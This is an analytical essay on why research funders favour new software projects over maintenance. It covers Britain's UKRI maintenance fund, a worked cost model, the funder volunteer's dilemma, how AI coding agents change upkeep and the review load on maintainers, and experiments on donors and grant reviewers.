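The panels' scores are better evidence than the queue, because reviewers looked at the quality of each proposal. They gave 64 applications the same grade, and 51 received no funding. If the grades were accurate, another £3 million would have done almost as much good as the first £3 million. This supports enlarging the fund, and may be part of the reason UKRI did so. The fund stood at £4.8 million when UKRI advertised Round 2 and has since grown by £1 million. Without the increase, the institute would have had enough left for about 12 small awards instead of 19.

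However, reviewers compared maintenance proposals only with each other, and many of the reviewers were research software engineers or experienced users of such software. Nobody asked them whether the 14th-best maintenance proposal was better than the best rejected proposal for a new tool or a malaria study.

The rejected applicants could help show whether the grants make a difference. The institute could follow the 51 teams that scored a 5 and got no money, and compare their software over the next few years with that of the 13 winners. Much of the evidence would be public, since anyone can see an open-source project's changes and bug reports. If the unfunded tools did nearly as well, the teams had other ways of coping, and their applications were a poor guide to need. If the tools broke or lost their developers while people still relied on them, that would be much stronger evidence for the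 fund than any count of applications.

Even then, UKRI would have to take the money from somewhere. The whole £5.8 million is about a thousandth of the £5.1 billion that UKRI committed to awards in 2025–26, so a fund ten times as large would still be only about 1% of the total. Applicants for ordinary grants would lose out, and UKRI already turns down four in five of them.

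## Theory: why a foundation might choose new projects

Foundations must choose between repairing an old tool and building a new one, a choice that reviewers for Britain's maintenance fund never faced. A hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose a foundation has $300,000 to spend over three years on saving researchers' time. An existing tool saves 8,000 hours a year and costs $100,000 a year to maintain. Without maintenance, its use falls by 30% a year, so it saves 5,600 hours in the first year, 3,920 in the second and 2,744 in the third. Paying for maintenance saves about 11,700 more hours over the three years.

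The foundation could instead spend the $300,000 on a new tool that has a 15% chance of success. A successful tool would also save 8,000 hours a year, but only from the second year, because somebody has to build it first. The expected gain is 15% of 16,000 hours, or 2,400, so upkeep looks almost five times as good.

But a company, a university or another foundation might have paid for the upkeep anyway. If the chance of that is 80%, the maintenance grant makes a difference only one time in five and saves about 2,350 hours on average, the same as the new-project grant.

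### When a preference becomes a bias

Upkeep is the better grant when

(1 − q) × U > p × N

where U is the number of hours upkeep would save if nobody else paid for it, q is the chance that somebody else would have paid, N is the number of hours a successful new tool would save, and p is its chance of success. With p at 15%, the foundation should choose the new tool only if it is about 80% sure that somebody else would rescue the old one. With p at 5% it would have to be 93% sure, and with p at 30%, 59% sure.

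The table also shows how the results change with how far ahead the foundation looks. In every case, the foundation spends $300,000 in the first three years and then stops, after which both tools lose 30% of their use each year. The figures are expected hours saved, rounded.

| Years counted | Upkeep, nobody else would pay | Upkeep, 80% chance somebody else would pay | New tool, 5% chance of success | New tool, 15% chance | New tool, 30% chance |
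|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,700 | 2,350 | 800 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 3,600 | 1,300 | 3,800 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 4,600 | 1,700 | 5,000 | 9,900 |

A longer time horizon raises every grant's total but hardly changes which grant is better. Impatience is also a poor explanation for preferring new tools, because the new tool saves no one any time in its first year.

The gap narrows if the foundation keeps paying, but upkeep still saves a little more than twice as many hours per dollar. Ten years of upkeep cost $1 million and save about 61,900 hours, or 6,200 for every $100,000. A new tool would need upkeep from the fourth year if it succeeded, so its expected cost over ten years is $405,000 and its expected savings are about 2,700 hours for every $100,000.

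If there is a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for the new tool, the foundation's expected gain from funding it falls from 2,400 hours to 1,200. If most funders prefer new projects, as the maintainers complain, a good proposal for a new tool is more likely to be funded elsewhere than a good proposal for upkeep. In that case, a foundation that wants its money to make a difference should lean towards upkeep.

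The example overstates the benefit of upkeep in one way. It counts every hour of lost use as a loss, but some people who abandon a broken tool will switch to another that works just as well. If half of them did, upkeep would save about 5,900 hours.

A foundation shows novelty bias when it funds the new tool even though realistic values of p and q favour upkeep. This can happen even if its staff have no particular preference for new things, because they may overrate the chance that new tools will succeed or assume too readily that somebody else will maintain old ones. Nobody can detect the bias from a single grant, since p and q are guesses. A foundation could check its guesses against its own records by counting how many of its new tools still have users after three years, and how many of the upkeep applicants it turned down found another funder.

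### How economists divide a budget between new roads and repairs

A real foundation can split its budget between new projects and maintenance, and economists have studied how governments should do this. *Filling potholes* (Rioja 2003) models why developing countries build new infrastructure while neglecting existing infrastructure. The best amount of maintenance depends on how productive infrastructure is and on how much a country is building relative to what it already has. In the model, foreign transfers pay for all new infrastructure and domestic taxes pay for all maintenance, much as a foundation might give a university a new tool and leave the university to find the running costs. Because the two sources of money are separate, the model cannot show how one funder should divide its budget.

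*Infrastructure Investment and Maintenance Expenditure* (Agénor, 2009) models that problem for a government that spends on both. In the model, maintenance makes public assets last longer and work better while they last. The invented example leaves out the second benefit, so a well-maintained tool may save more than 8,000 hours.

Dioikitopoulos and Kalyvitis (2008) added congestion, meaning that each extra user makes a road or port less useful to the others. They found that economies with little congestion need a minimum level of maintenance to keep growing. They also found that a government can raise the return on its infrastructure by moving money between construction and repair, which may spare it from raising taxes. Software has very little congestion, because one more user of a statistics library slows nobody down, so the first finding suggests that software may also need a minimum level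 of maintenance. The models describe the growth of whole economies, so they cannot give a figure for research software.

The right split between new projects and maintenance changes as a field ages. Foundations should mostly fund new tools in a field that has few, and spend a much larger share on maintenance in a field with hundreds of useful tools and a modest flow of new ones. A foundation that kept the same split for 20 years would probably have the wrong one for some of that time.

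### Credit for starting things

A foundation that wants recognition from its trustees, the public or other foundations gets more of it by starting projects than by maintaining them. Libraries that Andrew Carnegie paid to build are still called Carnegie libraries, although the towns usually paid to run them. Similarly, the first funder of a tool can take credit for creating it, while later funders can only take credit for keeping it available.

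Foundation staff may favor new projects because they enjoy starting them. Maintainers often suspect this, but there is little direct evidence about foundations. In an assessment of Larry Kramer's 11 years as head of the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, Inside Philanthropy's *Big Ideas, Big Giving* (2023) remarks that coming up with new initiatives is surely the most fun part of the job, but this is a journalist's guess. Developers seem to share the preference. Participants at the workshop behind *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* observed that contributors often want to move on to newer projects, and that some who stay do so out of obligation.

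Donors can be credited for funding upkeep as well as new projects. Universities persuade donors to pay a professor's salary indefinitely by naming the post after them, and a software project could name a maintainer's post in the same way. If foundations funded such posts much more readily than ordinary upkeep, the desire for recognition would explain much of their preference for new projects. Another test is whether anonymous donors favour new projects less than donors who publicise their gifts.

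Upkeep also produces less to report. When a maintainer prevents a failure, nobody sees it, and the programme officer (the foundation employee who chooses and oversees grants) cannot prove that the failure would otherwise have happened. The value of upkeep is obvious after a visible failure, which is why OpenSSL received much more money after Heartbleed than before.

Foundation leaders seem to worry less than they once did that the results of operating support are hard to assess. Buteau and colleagues report that by 2019, leaders no longer saw project grants as better than operating support for assessing results, accountability or innovation. Some nonprofit leaders still thought foundations avoided long-term operating grants because the impact of such grants is hard to assess. A foundation could test this explanation by randomly choosing half of the upkeep proposals it receives and adding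 to each an estimate of the hours researchers would lose if the tool broke. If the obstacle is that the benefits of upkeep are hard to see, those proposals should do better than the rest.

### Staff terms and strategy refreshes

Foundations may also favour new work because of how they organise their staff. The Hewlett Foundation limits programme officers to eight years. In a farewell post, one officer described the stages of the term as learning the field, deciding what to achieve, working on it, and handing over to a successor. The officer thought this sequence encourages staff to consider what legacy they want to leave. It is hard to build a legacy on grants that a predecessor chose, and before leaving, this officer closed out grants made under earlier strategies.

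Strategies also change on a schedule. Hewlett Foundation staff review each strategy every five years to keep the work current and effective, according to the foundation's *Evidence-Informed Policymaking*. A tool that needed ten years of support from Hewlett would have to keep its funding through two reviews and at least one change of programme officer. The change of officer may matter more than it seems. In Buteau and colleagues' survey, 31% of programme officers mentioned the foundation's relationship with the grantee as a factor in deciding who gets multi-year operating support, more than mentioned any other factor, and a new officer has to rebuild that relationship.

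The departing officer gave a good defence of term limits. People overvalue what they have built themselves, so staff who stay too long may keep funding a grantee or strategy that no longer deserves it. This bias favours old projects, and a foundation that removed every pressure for change might pay for tools that nobody needs. The officer was proud of helping local organisations build lasting capacity as well as of introducing new ideas, so a legacy need not consist only of new things.

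A strategy refresh does not necessarily end a foundation's support for a field. The Hewlett Foundation's *Kicking off our strategy refresh for international reproductive health* commits the foundation to the same two areas as before. The foundation's advertisement for a new head of performing arts grants describes nearly six decades of support, though the foundation also wants a "bold" new strategy. But a foundation can stay in a field for decades while repeatedly changing which organisations it funds, so a tool can lose its grant even if the foundation still supports the field.

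None of these documents shows that Hewlett rewards staff for starting new projects, so the claim that foundations judge programme officers on new portfolios remains a plausible guess. Hewlett's fixed terms would make it unusually easy to test. An officer's departure date does not depend on the quality of the grantees, so researchers could compare renewal rates in the two years before and after each departure. A sharp drop would suggest that turnover itself causes old projects to lose funding, but it would not show whether the new officers were wrong to drop them.

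### The fear of paying forever

One nonprofit leader in Buteau and colleagues' survey suspected foundations of "keeping the exit door open". Foundation staff are frank about this. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026) write in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* that few funders will support one strategy indefinitely, because needs exceed resources. They add that programme staff often have no control over the decision to leave, and that the burden of leaving falls mainly on grantees. Many foundations that intended to exist forever began paying for time-limited initiatives in the late 1990s, when strategic philanthropy became popular, according to *Exit Strategies* (2017).

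A promise to pay forever is expensive. An endowment that earned 5% a year after inflation would need $2 million to provide the $100,000 a year of upkeep in the example. Some technology founders and engineers are trying this approach. Open Source Endowment's *Our Mission* describes a fund, founded by more than 60 people in 2025, that is meant to support critical open-source projects from the returns on its capital.

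Research tools do not need a promise of that kind, because something better eventually replaces most of them. Suppose a foundation with $3 million a year builds new tools at $300,000 each, and 15% of them succeed. Each successful tool needs $100,000 a year for ten more years and is then retired. The foundation could start between six and seven tools a year, of which one would succeed on average. Once the programme had been running long enough, the foundation would have ten old tools to maintain, and its commitments would stop growing. It would then spend $1 million a year on upkeep and $2 million, two-thirds of its budget, on new tools.

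The calculation assumes that the foundation alone is responsible for its old tools and that it closes them on time, which may be the hard part. In *How much should software maintenance cost?*, Katz wondered whether a tool's original funders, its latest funders or all of them should pay for its upkeep, but had no answer. To test whether the fear of an endless commitment explains foundations' choices, researchers could ask programme officers to consider the same upkeep grant with and without a date for closing the tool. If officers refused both, their objection would have to be something else.

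### Waiting for another funder

Free riding between funders can favour new tools over old ones, though free riding by users does not. Many foundations know about an established tool, and each can hope that another will pay for it. A new tool is often an idea that one team has brought to one foundation, and if that foundation refuses, the tool may never exist. The foundation therefore expects its money to make more difference if it funds the new tool, but if every foundation reasons this way, nobody pays for the old one.

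Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose, in the invented example, that several foundations separately choose between spending $300,000 on the old tool's upkeep and spending it on new tools of their own. Each would rather pay for the upkeep than see the tool decline, but would prefer that another foundation pay. Their choices settle when each thinks there is just under an 80% chance that another will pay, because the two grants are then equally good. With two foundations, each pays about 80% of the time and the tool goes unfunded about 4% of the time. With five, each pays only a third of the time and the tool goes unfunded 14% of the time, rising to 19% with 20 foundations. More potential funders can therefore make a tool less likely to be funded, even though every foundation is making a reasonable choice. A single funder that pays for most of a field doesn't have this problem,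 because it can't expect anyone else to pay.

Foundations can avoid the dilemma by pooling their money. Simply Secure recommends coalitions in a guide that one such coalition paid for, and the Open Source for Science Fund is another attempt at pooling. Pooling sometimes works on a very large scale. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026), but the Apache Software Foundation, which also looks after widely used software, took in only $2.4 million. Pooling does not guarantee more money. The total did not grow when three more funders joined Ford and Sloan for the second round of infrastructure research grants.

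Researchers could use the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's programme to measure how often another funder steps in. The programme's successor has made far fewer grants, so they could follow the projects that lost this support and count how many find money elsewhere. The share that do would be a rough estimate of q, on which the foundation's choice depends.

### When preferring new work is sound

The best argument for foundations choosing new projects starts with their smaller budgets. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, awards hundreds of times as much in a year as the Open Source for Science Fund started with. If a government can pay for the upkeep of proven tools and a foundation can pay for ideas that a government panel would reject, each should do what the other cannot. Firms will not fund those ideas, because they cannot easily charge for free research software. Public agencies have to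 justify each failure to taxpayers, whereas a foundation answers mainly to its trustees and can accept failure in most of its projects.

That freedom is worth using only if the successes are large. In the example, a new tool with a 15% chance of success would have to save about 39,000 hours a year, almost five times what the old tool saves, to match the upkeep grant. Some tools have had effects of that size. But a foundation cannot use this argument to justify a tool that would be only slightly better than an existing one, as many new research tools are.

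Paying for upkeep can also discourage others from paying. If a university knows that a foundation will keep its most important tool going, it has less reason to create a permanent post for the developer. OpenSSL found paying customers partly because donations were unreliable. But a foundation that relies on this argument has to check whether other funders replace it after it withdraws. If it withdraws from ten tools and nobody replaces it at nine of them, it was not crowding out other funders at those nine.

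Some foundations try to avoid the choice by paying for things that would help many projects. The Sloan Foundation says its open-source programme focuses mainly on tooling, institutions, economic models and incentives rather than on individual projects. This could do more for upkeep than fixing bugs in a few packages, for example by persuading universities to employ maintainers permanently. But the approach depends on new institutions, and nobody knows how likely it is to fail.

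The last argument for funding new projects is that some existing tools should be abandoned, because something better exists or nobody needs them any more. U in the formula is small for these tools. The argument is correct for them but doesn't apply to heavily used tools, so a foundation should consider it separately for each tool.

### What AI coding agents change

Coding agents have made some kinds of upkeep far cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate its 535,496 lines of code by hand. With Anthropic's Claude models, he did it in 11 days. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which Sumner did not have to pay because Anthropic owns Bun. At the same rate per line, translating a 20,000-line research package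 would cost about $6,000, plus the time of whoever supervised it.

Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked whatever language the program was in. Most research software has no such suite, and without one an agent can produce a translation that runs but gives slightly wrong numbers. In *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou distinguishes a port, which keeps an old program's decisions, tests and odd special cases, from a rewrite from scratch, which throws away everything that developers learned from past bugs. He thinks that ports now take little work but that rewrites are as dangerous as ever. His own port still took a month of review, and he now depends on a model to change code that he cannot write himself.

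New tools are also taking less work to build. According to Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, seven engineers at Anthropic replaced the company's system for storing and tracking code in five months, and built a code review tool and several related systems in that time. A similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, though it was harder in some respects. Few research groups have Anthropic's engineers or its access to models.

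AI has sped up reviewing code less than writing it. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which AI cut the time contributors spend writing code by 58%, but the time maintainers spend evaluating proposals by only 26%. There is also much more to review. GitHub counted more than 17 million proposed changes a month from AI agents in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). That paper also examined 50 documents about how developers are responding, and the problem that came up most often was a shortage of reviewers.

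It is less certain how much of the new material is junk. The Linux Foundation's respondents estimated that a quarter of the changes proposed to their projects were low-quality AI work, and maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors put it at 31%. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) gives the sample as 234 people, who were estimating from memory. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular code repositories for proposals whose titles or labels marked them as AI junk. They found 1,786 in only 76 repositories, with 42% of them in just two. This count is a minimum, because most maintainers probably close a bad proposal without labelling it. It rose from 62 in January 2026 to more than 320 a month between May and July.

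AI reviewers may not reduce maintainers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with others who had not yet done so. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposed changes and saw about 14% more comments on each. Changes from human accounts were accepted slightly faster, and those from automated accounts more slowly. Xu and colleagues think that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more changes. But maintainers chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period.

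Some projects have responded by refusing code from outsiders. The web browser project Ladybird now accepts code only from its own maintainers. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* describes how the creator of the drawing tool tldraw closed it to outside changes, asking why he would want somebody else to write code if writing it is the easy part. This saves time now, but many maintainers began as outside contributors, so a project that admits none will have to find its next maintainer some other way.

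The quality of AI contributions can also improve quickly. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, complained that junk security reports were overwhelming the project. By April 2026 he said that the junk reports had stopped and that most of the good ones came from people using AI. Good reports still take time to act on. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* found that maintainers accepted 28% of 33,707 agent-written changes almost immediately, but that agents often abandoned a change when a reviewer asked for something that required judgement.

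Maintainers are putting some of the time they save into upkeep. In the Linux Foundation survey, 66% of developers said they spent it on technical debt, though 63% also spent it on new features. Anthropic and OpenAI have subsidised this work as well. Willison reports that each offered maintainers of popular projects six months of free access in early 2026. To qualify for Anthropic's offer, a project needed 5,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, or a million downloads from the main JavaScript package registry. That threshold would exclude many specialised research tools.

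AI's effect on a foundation's choice depends on which costs fall most. If AI halved the cost of upkeep and changed nothing else, the grant in the example would save the same 11,700 hours for $150,000. If it instead cut the cost of building a tool to a fifth, $300,000 would pay for five attempts and be expected to save 12,000 hours, about the same as upkeep, as long as the tools served different users. But cheaper code would not make researchers more likely to adopt a new tool, and each successful tool would need its own upkeep.

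AI could also weaken the case for upkeep by helping users repair a neglected tool themselves. If its use then fell by 10% a year instead of 30%, three years of paid upkeep would save about 4,500 hours instead of 11,700. That is still more than the new tool's 2,400, but a foundation could now choose the new tool with much less confidence that somebody else would pay for the old one, since a 50% chance would be enough.

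## Experiments on donors and grant reviewers

Grant records rarely show why a foundation chose one project over another, because any two projects differ in many ways at once. An experimenter can change one feature of a request for money and keep the rest the same. Experiments of this kind have found that ordinary donors dislike paying for administration, which seems to support the maintainers' complaint. But controlled tests on scientists who review grant proposals have found that they tend to mark down very novel ideas, which seems to contradict it.

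### Donors and overhead

Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014), in *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, tested how people react to overhead (what a charity spends on administration and fundraising). They first asked 449 undergraduates in southern California to choose which charity should receive $100, either Kids Korps USA, which organises young volunteers, or charity: water, which provides clean drinking water in developing countries. They then carried out one randomly selected student's choice.

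Students chose between two charities, Kids Korps and charity: water, and all of them heard that Kids Korps would take no overhead. When charity: water took none either, 73% chose it. The share was 67% at 5% overhead, a drop small enough to be chance, and 49% at 50% overhead. Other students heard that the overhead was 50% but that someone else had already paid it, and 71% chose charity: water. If students had seen high overhead as a sign of a badly run charity, someone else paying it should not have reassured them. Gneezy and colleagues concluded that people want their own money to reach the cause.

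The students may have switched for a simpler reason. At 50% overhead, the researchers sent charity: water only $50, while Kids Korps would have received $100. Switching to the charity that got twice as much was not obviously a mistake, so the laboratory result is weak evidence that people undervalue administration.

The field experiment is more convincing. In spring 2013 an education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had recently given to similar causes, asking for $20, $50 or $100 towards projects that cost $20,000 each. Gneezy and colleagues randomly divided the recipients into four groups of 10,000. One group received only the request. The others also read that a private donor had given $10,000, either as seed money, as a dollar-for-dollar match, or to cover all the fundraising overhead.

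| Use of the $10,000 gift | Share who donated | Total raised | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift mentioned | 3.36% | $8,040 | $23.93 |
| Seed money | 4.75% | $13,220 | $27.83 |
| Matching donations | 4.41% | $12,210 | $27.69 |
| Covering overhead | 8.55% | $23,120 | $27.04 |

Covering the overhead raised 75% more than seed money and 89% more than matching. It attracted more donors, while the average donation was about the same in all three groups. The charity had the same $10,000 whether it called the gift seed money or overhead money, so a donor who cared only about the project had no reason to respond differently. Matching should have been the most attractive offer, because it added a dollar to each dollar donated.

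Another mailing might not show an effect of this size. Gneezy and colleagues point out that matching raised donations by 52% in their experiment but by 19% in an earlier one. They also could not tell whether the overhead offer increased giving overall or drew money away from other charities. Only one group read anything about overhead, so mentioning it may itself have had some effect.

The foundation described its programme to all four groups as a new initiative, so the experiment did not compare starting something with keeping it going. Fixing bugs is also not overhead in the usual sense, because users need a working tool. At most, maintainers can conclude that people avoid costs that do not seem to go directly towards their gift's purpose, and that some funders may see repairs as such a cost.

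Gneezy and colleagues suggest that charities persuade a few large donors to pay for overhead, so that everyone else's money can go to programmes. A foundation could do something similar for software by paying the maintainer and leaving companies to sponsor new features. The grant would then attract other money as well as keep the tool running. In the field experiment, the $10,000 gift brought in $9,900 more from small donors when it paid for overhead than when it was seed money. But this works only if large donors do not share small donors' dislike of overhead, and the researchers tested no large donors. They also worried that advertising overhead-free giving could make overhead even less popular.

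### The nonprofit starvation cycle

*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes overhead aversion as part of a vicious cycle. In the account of Gregory and Howard, who both worked at the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, funders expect unrealistically low running costs and charities feel pressure to conform. Charities spend too little on staff, training and equipment, and report even less than they spend. The low figures confirm funders' expectations, and funders continue to demand more for less.

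Gregory and Howard studied four American youth charities, interviewed other charities and funders, and drew on earlier research. The four charities reported overhead of 13% to 22% of their spending, but the true figures were 17% to 35%. A separate study of more than 220,000 tax returns found that over a third of organisations reported no fundraising costs. Together these findings are strong evidence that charities understate overhead. The evidence that they spend too little on it consists mostly of examples, such as a youth network whose programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand. The evidence that the cycle sustains itself is the weakest, because testing this would take years of data on what funders expect and what charities then report.

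The donor experiments support only the claim that small donors avoid overhead. Gregory and Howard put more of the responsibility on institutions. In a survey they cite, 36% of charities felt pressure from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations. They found that foundations typically allowed 10% to 15% of a grant for indirect costs. One Bridgespan client spent about 31% of a government grant's value administering it, but the funder allowed only 13%.

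Maintainers who hide repairs inside proposals for new features behave much like these charities. A funder who sees a tool survive on grants for new features could reasonably conclude that upkeep costs very little and needs no funding of its own. Upkeep would then be underfunded even if the funder had no preference for new work. Gregory and Howard thought that funders had to act first, because a charity that was the only one to report its true costs could lose major funding. A maintainer who openly asks for two years of funding to fix bugs, while competitors promise new features, takes a similar risk.

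### Reviewers and very novel proposals

The experiment most often cited against the maintainers' complaint took place in a real grant competition at an American medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or what other evaluators thought. The 12 best proposals won $2,500 each, and the winning ideas shaped a later call for $1 million in seed grants.

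To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal could therefore count as novel by connecting two familiar subjects for the first time.

After adjusting for other differences, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. In an earlier draft, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, they estimated the penalty at 4.5 percentile places in the ranking per standard deviation of novelty.

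Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to reviewers but could not randomise how novel each proposal was, so this evidence is weaker than the word "randomised" suggests. Novel proposals may have differed in quality too. The researchers therefore adjusted for the applicant's publications and citations and for the proposal's topic and format. Without those adjustments, the novelty penalty was only 0.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

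Boudreau and colleagues could make the adjustments only for some proposals from the host university, which had 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. They found it reassuring that the adjustments explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as a separate allowance for every proposal would. With so few proposals and so many keywords to adjust for, I would expect that result even if they had missed something important. They also accept that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be accurate.

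The random assignment gives much better evidence about expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and the closest scored about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. If the same is true of software, established tools are at a disadvantage, because reviewers know the faults of tools they use but not those of tools that haven't been built. That could lead even reviewers who don't care about novelty to prefer new tools, though nobody has tested the idea on software.

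### Later evidence on grants

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, looked for the source of reviewers' caution by running experiments in two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw made-up scores that they believed came from other experts, and could then change their own.

Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by about 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by about 0.45. Part of this gap may arise because evaluators who have already given a high score have little room to raise it. When Lane and colleagues looked only at middling scores, the simplest comparison gave a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. The gap was larger when they compared the same evaluator's reactions to different proposals. Negative opinions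 probably carry more weight than positive ones, but how much more is uncertain.

Lane and colleagues did not vary the novelty of the proposals. They argue that sharing scores among reviewers favours proposals with the fewest weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. That preference might help a proposal for routine maintenance, which has few ways to fail. It would hurt the same proposal if the funder scored innovation, because every reviewer would notice the lack of it.

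Records of actual grants also suggest that funders are cautious. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined renewal decisions for more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Riskier grants were much less likely to be renewed on all four measures of risk, which included moving away from the investigator's earlier work. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* reports that the European Research Council, which exists to back high-risk research, was less likely to fund applicants with a record of highly novel work, even among those with excellent publications. *The geography of novel and atypical research* reports a similar result from a Swiss programme. These studies are observational, and the European and Swiss ones measure the novelty of applicants' past work rather than of their proposals.

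Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of scientists to choose between projects whose features the researchers varied. The scientists considered more than the average review score and preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. This preference weakened when budgets were tight but did not disappear. The researchers calculated that taking it into account would change the decision for 10% of projects near the funding cut-off. Funding agencies typically rank proposals by average score, so they can end up with a more cautious set of grants than the reviewers themselves would choose.

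AI may be making proposals more alike. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that NIH proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding and tended to resemble ideas that NIH had already funded. The writing may not be the cause, since people who use chatbots may differ from other applicants in ways that help them win. But if chatbots do imitate past winners, they will probably help applicants propose new projects based on familiar ideas, since most past winners were projects of that kind.

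### Journals seem to like novelty

The main evidence against a general dislike of novelty comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, editors favoured the most novel papers by 18 percentage points even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

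Missing data may exaggerate this preference. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to measure novelty from published papers, so they lost rejected manuscripts they could not trace to another journal, including about half of those *Cell* rejected. If other journals also turned down many of the novel ones, the remaining data would make novel papers look easier to publish than they are. The researchers still found a preference for novelty when they used the original manuscripts, which they had for some *Cell* submissions. Novel papers may face delays, however. Information Matters' *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022) describes an analysis of about 700,000 publications in which more novel papers took longer to get through journals.

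Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, offer a reason why grant reviewers and journals might behave differently even if neither is biased. Scientists value results that change their minds, which can happen only if they doubted the idea beforehand. A finished paper includes results that can overcome those doubts, but a grant applicant doesn't have them yet. The same surprising idea can therefore do badly as a proposal and well as a paper.

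By this reasoning, an established tool's record, which Eghbal thought the best argument for funding upkeep, should also help overcome reviewers' doubts. Gross and Bergstrom's model concerns scientific questions rather than tools, so this is only an analogy.

### How cautious reviewers can end up funding only new projects

Funders decide what people may apply for before reviewers score anything. The competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied was meant to help researchers start projects and collect preliminary data. Even the least novel of the 150 proposals was for starting research, so no money would have gone to maintenance even if evaluators had marked down every novel proposal.

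Evaluators preferred moderately novel proposals to those with very little novelty. A plan to fix bugs has almost none, so it would probably lose to a modest new study if the rules allowed it to compete and the same pattern applied. Maintainers who add a few new features to a repair proposal may be supplying the amount of novelty that reviewers like. But reviewers might judge maintenance quite differently from research. The panels for Britain's maintenance fund, which compared maintenance proposals only with each other, thought that most of them deserved funding.

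None of this explains why funders write rules that favour new projects, and experiments on reviewers cannot, because reviewers do not write the rules.

Programme officers at foundations are also in a different position from the people in these experiments. The donors gave about $20 in response to a letter. The evaluators read anonymous proposals and were not affected by the results. A programme officer often knows the applicants, decides whom to invite, and has to defend the grant to trustees. Knowing the applicants could make the officer less sensitive to wording than a small donor, but the pressure to start something of one's own could have the opposite effect. The size of the effects among donors and academics is therefore a poor guide to their size in a foundation.

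### An experiment on upkeep and new work

None of the researchers above varied whether a proposal was for upkeep or for something new. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews randomised experiments within real peer review and notes that little research has tested cause and effect. Funders have been slow to help with such tests. According to Brookings (2023), NIH had changed how it awards grants several times but had never introduced a policy as an experiment.

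A foundation could test for this bias during an ordinary grant round, because applicants can honestly describe many jobs as either maintenance or something new, such as the X-ray simulator's move to a modern graphics standard. The foundation could ask each applicant for two accurate summaries of the same work, one about keeping the tool usable and the other about what would be new. Both would give the same tasks, budget and expected benefit. Staff would then randomly choose which summary each programme officer read. If officers consistently scored the "new" version higher, the difference would be due to the wording alone.

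Wording is only part of the question, because funding a new tool is different from funding an old one. Researchers could also write pairs of proposals, one to maintain an established tool and one to build a new tool, with the same stated cost and number of hours saved. Randomly varying a few other details would help explain any preference.

| What the researchers change | What a preference for new work, or a change in it, would suggest |
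|---|---|
| Only the description of the same work | A preference means that wording alone sways staff |
| The work itself, with equal stated costs and benefits | A preference means that staff favour new work or doubt the stated benefits of upkeep |
| A note that no other funder will pay for either project | A smaller preference means that staff were relying on others to pay for upkeep |
| A score sheet with no mark for innovation | A smaller preference means that the scoring rules were partly responsible |

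The experiment need not be large. In Boudreau and colleagues' data, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after allowing for differences between evaluators and between proposals. If programme officers' scores varied as much, about 360 scores, eight from each of 45 officers, would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point preference. Buteau and colleagues' survey reached more than twice as many officers, so this simplest version looks feasible. Testing whether a note or a new score sheet changed the preference by half a point would take about four times as many scores.

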